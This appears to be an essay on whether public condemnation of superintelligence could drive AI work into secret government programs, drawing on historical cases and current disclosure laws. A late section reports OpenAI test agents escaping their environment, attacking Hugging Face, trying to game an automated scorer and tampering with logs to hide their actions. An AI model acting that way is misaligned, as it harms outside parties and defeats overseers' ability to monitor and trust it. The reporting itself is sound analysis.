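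Efforts to keep a program secret can also reveal it. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, the chemist Irving Langmuir told a Senate committee after the war that the military had refused to let British and American atomic scientists attend a Moscow meeting in June 1945, and that this should have tipped off the Russians. The Russians already knew about the bomb project by then, but a less well-informed rival might have learned of it this way.

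### Could people inside stop a mistake?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn off the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe did the first calculations and found that the reaction would lose heat too fast to sustain itself. Others at Los Alamos went over the problem again before the first bomb test. A secret program thus successfully checked for a catastrophic accident without help from outsiders.

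The Manhattan Project's safety calculation worked under favorable conditions. Known physics could answer the question, the few people able to answer it had clearances, and nobody on the project stood to gain from a wrong answer. A secret laboratory building superintelligence would lack the first condition, because nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent calculation. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, writes in his RUSI commentary that the atomic scientists calculated that the danger was negligible before they went ahead, whereas leading AI scientists say they have no technical means in sight of controlling a system smarter than people.

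Objections to the project's purpose fared much worse. By late 1944 its officials were more or less convinced that Germany posed no atomic threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos that December. Arjun Makhijani, who has written about the choice of targets, reports that Rotblat was not allowed to discuss his decision with his colleagues. Geoffrey Miller's theory of stigma depends on people seeing others walk away in disgust, but the Army kept Rotblat's colleagues from learning why he had left.

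In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under Franck argued against using the bomb on a city without warning. The Franck Report reached the government. Stimson's advisory committee asked a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, to consider a harmless demonstration, and the panel rejected the idea. The dissenting scientists had still made their case to people with influence over the decision.

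Szilard tried again in July with a petition to the president, which about 70 Chicago scientists signed. He sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. There is no evidence that Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Wellerstein concludes that scientists with influence lobbied for things the authorities already found acceptable, and that the military deliberately blocked the few who wanted something different.

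The president may have known less than he needed to. Wellerstein argues, in work summarized by the American Institute of Physics, that Truman did not grasp until after the bombing that Hiroshima was a city and not a military installation, and that he had no warning of the second bomb. Other historians may read the record differently. But the order of late July clearly let the Air Force drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third would be ready within a week. Truman then ordered that nobody drop it without his express authority. That order was effective, but he gave it only after two cities had been bombed.

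Secrecy also hid harm that had little to do with winning the war. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to see how the body handled it, in nearly every case without meaningful consent. Most Americans first heard of this in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. Doctors outside secret programs also abused patients in those years, so classification does not fully explain the experiments, but it does explain much of the silence about them. In 1947 a commission official instructed staff not to release documents on human experiments that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

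At Hanford, the Army stored radioactive and chemical waste in makeshift ways, expecting to deal with it properly when there was less hurry. Later managers did the same for decades, and Hanford came to be regarded as the most contaminated site in the country.

The calculation about the atmosphere is somewhat reassuring for people who, like Tegmark, mainly fear losing control of the technology. But the people who objected to using the bomb could not take their case to anyone outside, so the rest of the record offers little comfort to those who, like Ball, mainly fear tyranny.

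### Civilian control and the hydrogen bomb

Once the war ended, scientists could argue in public. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new atomic commission sweeping powers. Groves, Bush and Conant supported it. According to the official history *The Manhattan Project*, many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it, mainly because they thought it left the military with too much control. They organized, lobbied Congress and helped defeat the bill. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created a wholly civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project in January 1947.

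This was the dissenters' one major success, but it was incomplete and came after the secret was out. Congress changed the bill so much that the final act undermined many of the scientists' positions. The act kept nuclear materials in government hands and created a legal category called "restricted data", which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless officials released it. Civilians inherited the wartime project's secrecy and made it permanent. Wellerstein found in his doctoral dissertation, *Knowledge and the Bomb*, that most of the people involved in the project had believed this secrecy would be strictly temporary.

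Their first great test was the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Los Alamos scientists had estimated at the end of the war that making the world's atmosphere dangerously radioactive would take at least 10,000 ordinary atomic bombs, but perhaps as few as ten hydrogen bombs.

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The advisers, led by Oppenheimer, met in secret that October and unanimously recommended against it. Six of them wrote that the weapon should never be produced. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other nations to renounce it. Three of the five commissioners also opposed going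 ahead.

This moral condemnation came from some of the people best able to build the weapon, and they had a formal channel for expressing it. But the military, several influential scientists and the leaders of the congressional atomic committee pressed for the bomb, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on it would continue. The public had heard a little by then, because a senator had let the subject slip on television in November. But the advisers' reasons remained classified for more than twenty years, so voters could not weigh them.

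Openness might not have changed the result. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and a frightened public might have demanded an American one even faster. We also can't measure the relative danger of government and private projects from this history, because there was no private atomic bomb project to compare with the Army's. A chemical company building a bomb in 1943 would also have kept secrets, and might have buried its waste just as carelessly. But it could not have turned away a Senate committee by invoking national security, or classified its scientists' objections.

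## Has public condemnation driven other programs into secrecy?

The Manhattan Project can't show where condemned work goes, because nobody condemned atomic research before the Army took it over. For several other programs that did face condemnation, it helps to ask what the critics condemned, who ran the work before, where it went, whether it grew or shrank, and how outsiders found out.

None of these cases shows a condemned private industry moving into a classified state program. In nearly all of them, a government already owned the work or was paying for it. They therefore provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's research would move to an agency, and rather more about what governments do when the public condemns something they want to keep.

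| Case | What critics condemned | Who ran it before | Where the work went | Size afterwards | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Information Awareness (US, 2003) | Searching personal records for signs of terrorism | A Pentagon research agency and its contractors | Partly to a research group at the National Security Agency | Probably smaller | A reporter's documents and sources, 2006 |
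| Soviet germ weapons (1972) | All biological weapons | The Soviet state | Stayed with the state, largely under civilian cover | Much larger | Defectors, from 1989 |
| Japanese germ weapons (after 1925) | Use of germ weapons in war | Nobody in Japan | The army | Over 10,000 staff by 1939 | Prisoners of war, investigators and a Soviet trial |
| MIT and Stanford laboratories (1969–70) | Weapons research at universities | The universities, largely on Pentagon money | Independent nonprofits | Similar | The universities announced it |
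| Project Maven (US, 2018) | Google's work on drone video | Google and other Pentagon contractors | Other contractors | Larger | Google announced its exit |
| US germ weapons (1969) | Biological weapons | The US Army | Ended, apart from defensive research | Much smaller | The president announced it |
| Iraq's nuclear program (1981) | Israel bombed a reactor | The Iraqi state | A secret state program | Much larger | Inspectors, after the 1991 war |

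### A surveillance program under new names

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began Total Information Awareness after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its researchers built software to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and the personal records of people in the United States. John Poindexter, who ran the program, had played a central part in the Iran-Contra scandal as President Reagan's national security adviser, which made the program even easier to hate. By the time DARPA sent Congress a report lawmakers had demanded in 2003, it had renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. Poindexter resigned that August, and Congress cut off the program's funding the following month.

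Much of the work on Total Information Awareness (TIA) continued. Shane Harris reported in National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) that two of the most important parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a group at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters. One was the prototype that tied TIA's tools together. Hicks & Associates, a Virginia consulting firm, had won a $19 million contract to build it in 2002. After Congress acted, a Hicks executive told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that they would now call the work "Basketball". The other part, Genoa II, which helped analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail". Funding often continued under the same contracts.

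Harris had documents and intelligence sources, but some of the evidence was public. A Defense Department list of agreements used the exact wording of the old TIA contract to describe Basketball, and a government press release about Topsail nearly repeated the official description of Genoa II.

Members of Congress were not fully informed about what happened to TIA's projects. In February 2006, Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the fight to close TIA, asked the heads of American intelligence whether its projects had gone to other agencies. Democracy Now! later broadcast the exchange in *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*. According to National Journal, the director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the year before, offered to answer in closed session.

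But Congress had allowed some of this work to continue. The 2003 law that publicly ended TIA made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" used in foreign intelligence against terrorism, and described these tools in a classified annex. Lawmakers limited their use to operations abroad or against people who were not American citizens. This is a small example of the national security exemption that Bostrom worries about.

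It is harder to say how much work moved. *TIA Reboots* (2006), on 9 February, quoted a Newsweek passage in which two officials said that "the core of TIA" survived as Topsail. Two weeks later, Harris reported that an Air Force spokesman said Topsail was being cancelled for lack of funds. Harris could confirm funding for Basketball only until September 2004. ARDA had also been pursuing its own ways to analyze large volumes of phone and e-mail traffic, and its staff regularly discussed their work with TIA's. ARDA would have done some of its work after 2003 anyway, so not all of it should be counted as displaced from TIA.

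The surviving work may have become more dangerous. TIA's prototype included technology to protect privacy, and National Journal reported that ARDA may have dropped it or scaled it back. If so, the public outcry led to weaker privacy protection. The officials who spoke to Newsweek thought the surviving program intruded less on civil liberties than the NSA's surveillance did, but they were insiders, and nobody outside could inspect the program to check their claim.

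Total Information Awareness (TIA) is the best example of condemned work becoming classified. Critics made the move easier by directing much of their anger at the program's ominous name and notorious manager, both of which officials could replace in a few months. A campaign that teaches people to despise OpenAI or its chief executive could be evaded in the same way.

### The Soviet Union and the convention it broke

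The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Britain wrote the first draft, which also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. Leitenberg told a congressional committee that American and Soviet negotiators took both provisions out (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has no inspectors.

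The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. The dates don't support the common claim that this proves bans drive dangerous work underground. The state began the program in 1928, and Soviet leaders chose to expand it before signing. Leitenberg writes that the Central Committee approved the massive expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the decision sometime between 1969 and 1971.

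Soviet leaders expanded the program partly because, according to Zilinskas, Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Biologists who wanted to bring genetic engineering into the country "played the military card" by presenting it to the leadership as a source of weapons. Miller expects stigma to drive talent away from an activity, but these scientists sought a military sponsor because it was the surest way to get laboratories. This should worry anyone who counts on scientists to refuse. American AI researchers have much better-funded alternatives, at least while private investors remain willing to pay them.

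From 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American germ and chemical weapons. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the program was continuing in secret. The rest of the government did not find out until early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists from the Soviet program and concluded that the deception made no difference to the decision to expand it. The Central Committee papers he has seen never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the papers from the time of the decision remain classified.

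The Soviet program expanded to a peak staff of between 25,000 and 32,000, in 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By comparison, the American wartime center at Camp Detrick in Maryland employed about 4,000, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Many of the Soviet staff worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. About half of Biopreparat's staff did work on cures and antidotes. Estimates of the number of sites differ, perhaps because weapons laboratories were so hard to distinguish from vaccine laboratories. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

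Condemnation had encouraged Soviet leaders to hide germ weapons long before 1972. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but not their acquisition or stockpiling (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the Soviet defense chief, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an aggressor that used them first. He had not admitted to anything illegal, but civilian leaders were appalled, Zilinskas writes, because Soviet propaganda held that only ruthless capitalist states possessed these weapons. Stigma gave them a reason to hide weapons they could legally own, but not to get rid of them.

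The program was also dangerous to the people around it. In 1937 a deputy director unknowingly infected himself with plague, traveled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. The government moved his institute to an island. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade, leaving foreign scientists to argue about whether the accident had happened.

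Exposure did not end the program. In October 1989 the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the program existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it. According to Leitenberg, Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev too. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992 and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who ran it, but the officers kept their jobs. Talks on inspecting the military laboratories broke down in 1996, and in 2014 three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

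This evidence weakens the case for banning superintelligence without inspections, but it does not show that the convention made things worse. If the Soviet Union had never signed, it would very likely have expanded the program anyway, and Western governments would have had no treaty to invoke against it in 1990.

### Did a treaty inspire Shiro Ishii?

Some even claim that condemnation can give people the idea for a weapon. Shiro Ishii was a Japanese army doctor who later commanded Unit 731, a secret unit in occupied Manchuria that killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. As the story goes, he read about the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and reasoned that any weapon people bothered to ban must be worth having.

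The evidence for the story is thin. Tsuchiya (2005), a philosopher in Osaka, states it as fact but gives no source, though the rest of his paper is heavily sourced. Tsuneishi (2005), who has studied the subject for thirty years, introduces it with "It is said" in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*. Neither cites a letter, a memorandum or a named witness. Johnson (2021) explains in *A Scientific Method to the Madness of Unit 731’s Human Experimentation* that the Japanese army burned almost all the records of the experiments at the end of the war. Documents that might have settled the question may have been lost then, or may never have existed, since a junior doctor's thoughts in 1925 were unlikely to be recorded.

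Ishii had other reasons to believe in germ weapons. He spent two years visiting research facilities in Europe and the United States before setting up his Tokyo laboratory in 1932. Germany had used germs for sabotage in the First World War, and France had a research program between the wars, so he could have picked up the idea from either country. Japan also had little reason to feel bound by the protocol. It did not ratify it until after the Second World War, according to the editorial *Chemical and biological weapons*.

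The story could still be true, and it is easy to imagine an official reasoning as Ishii supposedly did after hearing that thousands of scientists consider superintelligence more dangerous than the hydrogen bomb. But it is weak evidence. Even if true, it describes an army starting a new program when there was no private work to move into secrecy.

There is better evidence that moral condemnation of human experiments affected the program's secrecy. Tsuneishi writes that the people involved knew such experiments were inhumane and thought secret units were necessary for that reason. They set up the first one in 1932 in a Manchurian village, where all the doctors used false names, and began experimenting on prisoners there in the fall of 1933. After 16 captives escaped in September 1934, the army built a much stronger prison and laboratory at Pingfan, near Harbin. The moral rule against killing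 patients was about as strong as moral rules get, but Ishii responded to it by moving his experiments to a place where the victims had no protectors instead of stopping them.

It did not stop him from recruiting scientists either. The first secret unit had about ten doctors and a hundred other staff. In the spring of 1938 eight researchers from Kyoto Imperial University joined what was now Unit 731, and more followed. Other professors did contract research in their own university laboratories. By the end of 1939 the whole network employed 10,045 people, but that figure overstates the weapons work because many of them purified water for the troops, which was useful to the army and also provided excellent cover.

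Ishii's weapons killed many Japanese soldiers. In 1942 his men spread cholera and other diseases during a campaign in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, and Japanese troops then marched into the contaminated area. More than 10,000 fell ill and over 1,700 died, according to a captured Japanese medic. Tsuneishi says only better communication among the troops could have prevented such a disaster, but that was difficult because the army had to keep the program secret.

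Between 1945 and 1947, American investigators pieced together what Shiro Ishii's biological weapons program had done. The United States wanted the program's data, so it gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity and kept the findings in intelligence channels. When the Soviet Union tried twelve captured Japanese personnel in 1949, American officials dismissed the trial as communist propaganda. A rival government can learn about a secret program decades before the public gets a reliable account of it.

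### Laboratories that left the university

Student protesters in 1969 condemned universities for helping to fight the Vietnam War. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they targeted the Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance system for the Apollo moon landings and also worked on guidance for nuclear missiles. At Stanford, they targeted the Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory the university controlled, as well as classified research on campus.

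Both universities responded by giving up control of the laboratories. Stanford cut its ties with the research institute in 1970. MIT renamed its laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and made it independent in 1973. Both laboratories kept working for the Pentagon, and Draper's engineers designed guidance for the Trident missiles that American submarines still carry.

Many of the Stanford protesters had asked the university to keep the institute and control its research more tightly, because an institute that answered to the university would have to listen to students and faculty. When the institute became independent, military research moved off campus, but the protesters had no more say over it than over the work of any other defense contractor.

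Both laboratories moved away from people who were in a position to object, though not into secrecy in the ordinary sense, since they had done classified work for years. A frontier developer could do much the same by spinning off a defense subsidiary with its own staff and building, without any government agency taking it over.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program, begun in 2017, that uses AI to identify objects in drone video. Google was one of its contractors, but most Google employees did not know this until early 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

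This was a clear victory for the protesters, but the Pentagon got around it fairly easily. Palantir, a data company that has sought military and intelligence work since its early days, took over a large part of the project. Amazon and Microsoft also won contracts. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven software. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

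Maven does support one part of the worry about superintelligence, because stigma changed who did the work more than how much got done. After workers at Google objected, the work went to companies whose employees had chosen to serve the military and were much less likely to object. But it went from one private contractor to others, and the Pentagon was in charge throughout.

Google's employees objected to the military customer, and might have been happy to use the same software to find lost hikers. Their stigma discouraged work for the military, whereas critics of the superintelligence campaign fear that stigma would drive development into classified government programs. Researchers who share the employees' objection would resist moving into such a program, so an agency recruiting from the frontier developers would have to find enough people who don't share it. Maven suggests that it could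 find some, although far more people can build software that recognizes trucks in a video than can train the world's best AI model.

### What Nixon gave up

The United States had a large biological weapons program until Nixon announced its end on 25 November 1969. The Army destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. Part of Fort Detrick, the old wartime camp, went to the National Cancer Institute, and the production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, became a federal center for research on toxic chemicals. Some of the scientists moved to the cancer institute, and some stayed to work for the Army on vaccines and other defenses, which the 1972 convention allows. Others had to find new jobs.

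Supporters of stigma hope for this outcome, in which a government gives up a condemned weapon and moves its laboratories to better work. The evidence that the United States really did give up the weapon is unusually good. Soviet intelligence had strong reasons to look for a hidden American program, and a double agent had told it that one existed. Leitenberg writes that it never seems to have found where such work could have been taking place between 1971 and 1992.

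Some secret activity continued after Nixon's renunciation, but on a far smaller scale than the program he closed. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, against Nixon's orders. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials defended the work as research into the threat.

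It is hard to tell how much stigma influenced Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons. Critics of chemical and biological weapons had been gaining ground since 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had added to the opposition. But Nixon was keeping the hydrogen bomb, and his advisers also thought that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little military use for germ weapons.

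The American and Soviet governments faced the same condemnation at the same time, and the most important difference between their decisions was how useful each thought germ weapons were. The United States thought they were of little use and closed its program publicly, while the Soviet Union thought they had a future and expanded its program in secret. Officials' views of usefulness would probably matter just as much for superintelligence, so a campaign has more to gain by persuading officials that they could not control it than by embarrassing them.

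### A bombed reactor in Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce material for a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a covert nuclear weapons program. Iraqi scientists had been moving gradually toward the ability to build a bomb, but they had no firm decision or proper organization behind them until Saddam Hussein provided both after the attack. They had to take a slower technical route and wasted much effort, but a decade later they were close to success. War in 1991 stopped them, and only the inspectors who followed discovered how far they had got.

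The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor provides very little evidence about stigma, although people sometimes cite it to argue that trying to stop a technology drives it into secrecy. A leader whose country has just been attacked has a reason to want a deterrent that a leader facing a petition does not. The case is relevant to proposals to enforce a ban on AI by destroying data centers.

### The cases that are missing

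Known cases probably understate how often condemned work continues in secret, because any list like this one leaves out programs that are still secret. The Soviet program would have been missing until 1989, and a historian writing in 1985 might have called the convention a success. Harris would have had a harder time tracing TIA if its new managers had written fresh descriptions for their press releases.

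A second bias works in the opposite direction. Defectors, hearings and long books document secret germ weapons programs, while a program that officials quietly drop leaves a few files that hardly anyone reads. Sweden studied building an atomic bomb in the 1950s and gave up the idea in the 1960s after strong opposition inside its governing party, but few people outside Sweden have heard of it. Programs that nobody dared to propose are even harder to study, though a taboo may have its greatest effect by preventing such proposals.

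These biases could make the displacement share look too high or too low. Suppose, for illustration, that governments hide 5 of 20 condemned programs and close the other 15, so the true share is a quarter. If four of the hidden programs come to light and historians write about only four of the closed ones, the share among recorded programs will be half. If only one hidden program comes to light, it will be one in five. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth, so counting recorded cases cannot give a value for the displacement share.

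No known private industry has moved into classified government programs because of public condemnation. Secrecy is a poor explanation for this, because the nationalization of a whole industry would be hard to hide. The conditions for such a move may simply be rare. The public has condemned plenty of private industries, but most of them made things that no intelligence agency wanted, such as cigarettes. When the state did want the product, as with missiles, it was usually the customer from the start. Frontier AI is unusual because private companies lead the field with their own money while governments increasingly want what they are making. The lack of a precedent is therefore only weak evidence that such a move won't happen.

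The closest precedent for a private company continuing publicly condemned work inside a classified program is Hicks & Associates, the consulting firm that kept building the prototype for Total Information Awareness (TIA) under another name. But the Pentagon had ordered the prototype and paid for all of it, so Hicks had no other buyer to lose when the scandal broke. OpenAI, by contrast, has hundreds of millions of users and could try to keep them.

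## How much can outsiders see now, and what would classification remove?

A classified program would hide AI development from outsiders who might catch a mistake or object to its purpose. How much danger this adds depends on how much those outsiders can see when private companies do the work. In late 2026, they can learn a fair amount about the models companies sell, but very little about the ones companies keep for themselves.

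| Source of information | Private developer, late 2026 | Classified program |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports | One for each major model, on terms the company largely sets | None for the public |
| Independent testing | Evaluators whom the company invites | Testers with clearances, if the agency wants them |
| Incident disclosure | Compulsory for a few serious kinds, voluntary for the rest | Internal reports, and sometimes a briefing for Congress |
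| Audits | Promised under a voluntary accord | Inspectors general |
| Courts | Plaintiffs can demand internal documents | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
| Press | Reporters can talk to staff, customers and victims | Sources risk prison |
| Staff who speak out | Can resign and criticize the company in public | Can complain through official channels |
| Securities filings | Listed companies must disclose material risks | Contractors leave out classified details |

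### What companies have to publish

With each major model, a frontier developer usually publishes a system card, a long document describing how the company tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Companies began publishing these cards voluntarily, and several also let outside evaluators test a model before release. The evaluators need the company's permission, so they see only what it agrees to show them.

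California has turned part of this custom into law. *SB 53*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each frontier model they release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Under the law, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

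According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the law only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. It sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework. But once the framework is public, critics can compare it with what the company does. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group didn't need a leak to make this accusation. OpenAI denied it, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

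New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

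None of the American laws gives the public a right to inspect a laboratory. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 requiring annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 he signed two bills that set standards for AI audits and create a state registry of auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported, but SB 53 still doesn't require a company to hire an auditor.

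### A one-page promise on audits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (meaning AI in general) goes further than SB 53 on audits, at least on paper. Each of the six companies that signed it in September agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

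The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and President Trump described the approach as "self-policing". It creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the terms), so one company could commission a thorough audit and another a superficial one, and both would comply. The auditors report to the board, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place.

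An auditor who can embarrass a company in front of its own directors still has some influence. But three of the accord's four layers of control are inside the company, so it adds less to outside scrutiny than it appears to.

### What Anthropic's shareholders learn

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold $81.3 billion of them. A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and less detailed accounts every quarter, and warn investors about material risks. Executives who mislead investors can face lawsuits and prosecution, so these documents are stronger evidence than a blog post.

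Anthropic's prospectus contains about 94 pages of risks. One is a "catastrophic AI-related incident" whose damages could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company's accounts also indicate how much it plans to build. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost entirely on computing capacity, and must pay $69.8 billion of that in the next 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

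But investors mostly want to know about threats to the share price, and a long list of warnings also protects the company from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that Anthropic's AI would do more and more of the work of building its successors. That is useful to know about a company that says it worries about superintelligence, but new shareholders can do little about it because the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote.

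### The Hugging Face attack as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

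The public soon learned much more. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research groups, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had behaved. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most news stories had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those. Trying to trick the scorer is more worrying than ordinary cheating for anyone who plans to rely on automated checks.

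OpenAI apparently didn't have to tell the public any of this. A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

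When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August reports showed that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of those actions. That makes deception much easier to argue, but the official had given his view of the law 16 days earlier. A company may have to publish a detailed investigation voluntarily before anyone can tell whether the law required a report.

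OpenAI also set limits on the investigators. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident. They therefore gave a good account of what the agents did but said almost nothing about whether the people managing the agents should have stopped them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, among other things, interviews with staff, complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved.

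Other incidents took longer to come out. The Australian government learned only months later that an AI agent had entered a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The July incident was disclosed quickly in large part because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

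If the agents had belonged to a classified program, Hugging Face would still have noticed the break-in and could still have announced it. But the agency running the program could have kept quiet about its role, leaving the public to blame criminals or China. METR would not have received some 1,300 transcripts, and people would probably still believe that the agents wanted the answers. Members of Congress might have received a briefing, but they could not have shared it with the AI researchers best able to explain it.

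### Models that companies keep to themselves

The main model in the attack was what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls an "internal-only research model". Customers had never used it, and it had no system card. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, it was also outside the EU's reporting duties, which begin when a company puts a model on the market.

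Unreleased models matter most for superintelligence. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. They also expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. If a company ever builds a superintelligence, the company will probably have it for some time before anyone can buy it.

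California receives summaries of the risks from these internal models, but the legislature exempted those summaries, incident reports and certain employee reports from public records requests. State officials who want to share these documents must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security. Arnold and Llerena also complain that some state laws restrict sharing such information with anyone else, so an important warning could remain with an Illinois agency that has no power to act on it.

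Classification would therefore remove less outside visibility than a comparison of published documents would suggest. A secret model at OpenAI and one at the National Security Agency are both hidden from the public today. They differ mainly in what happens when something goes wrong or when an insider decides the public should know.

### Who is told about a classified program

People outside the executive branch examine classified programs. The Pentagon's most closely held work takes place in special access programs, where even people with a top-secret clearance need to be on an approved list. The law requires the Pentagon to report on these programs every year to the congressional committees that authorize and fund the military, and to notify them before starting a new one. If the secretary of defense decides some of the information is too sensitive, he can limit it to the chairman and the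 senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all.

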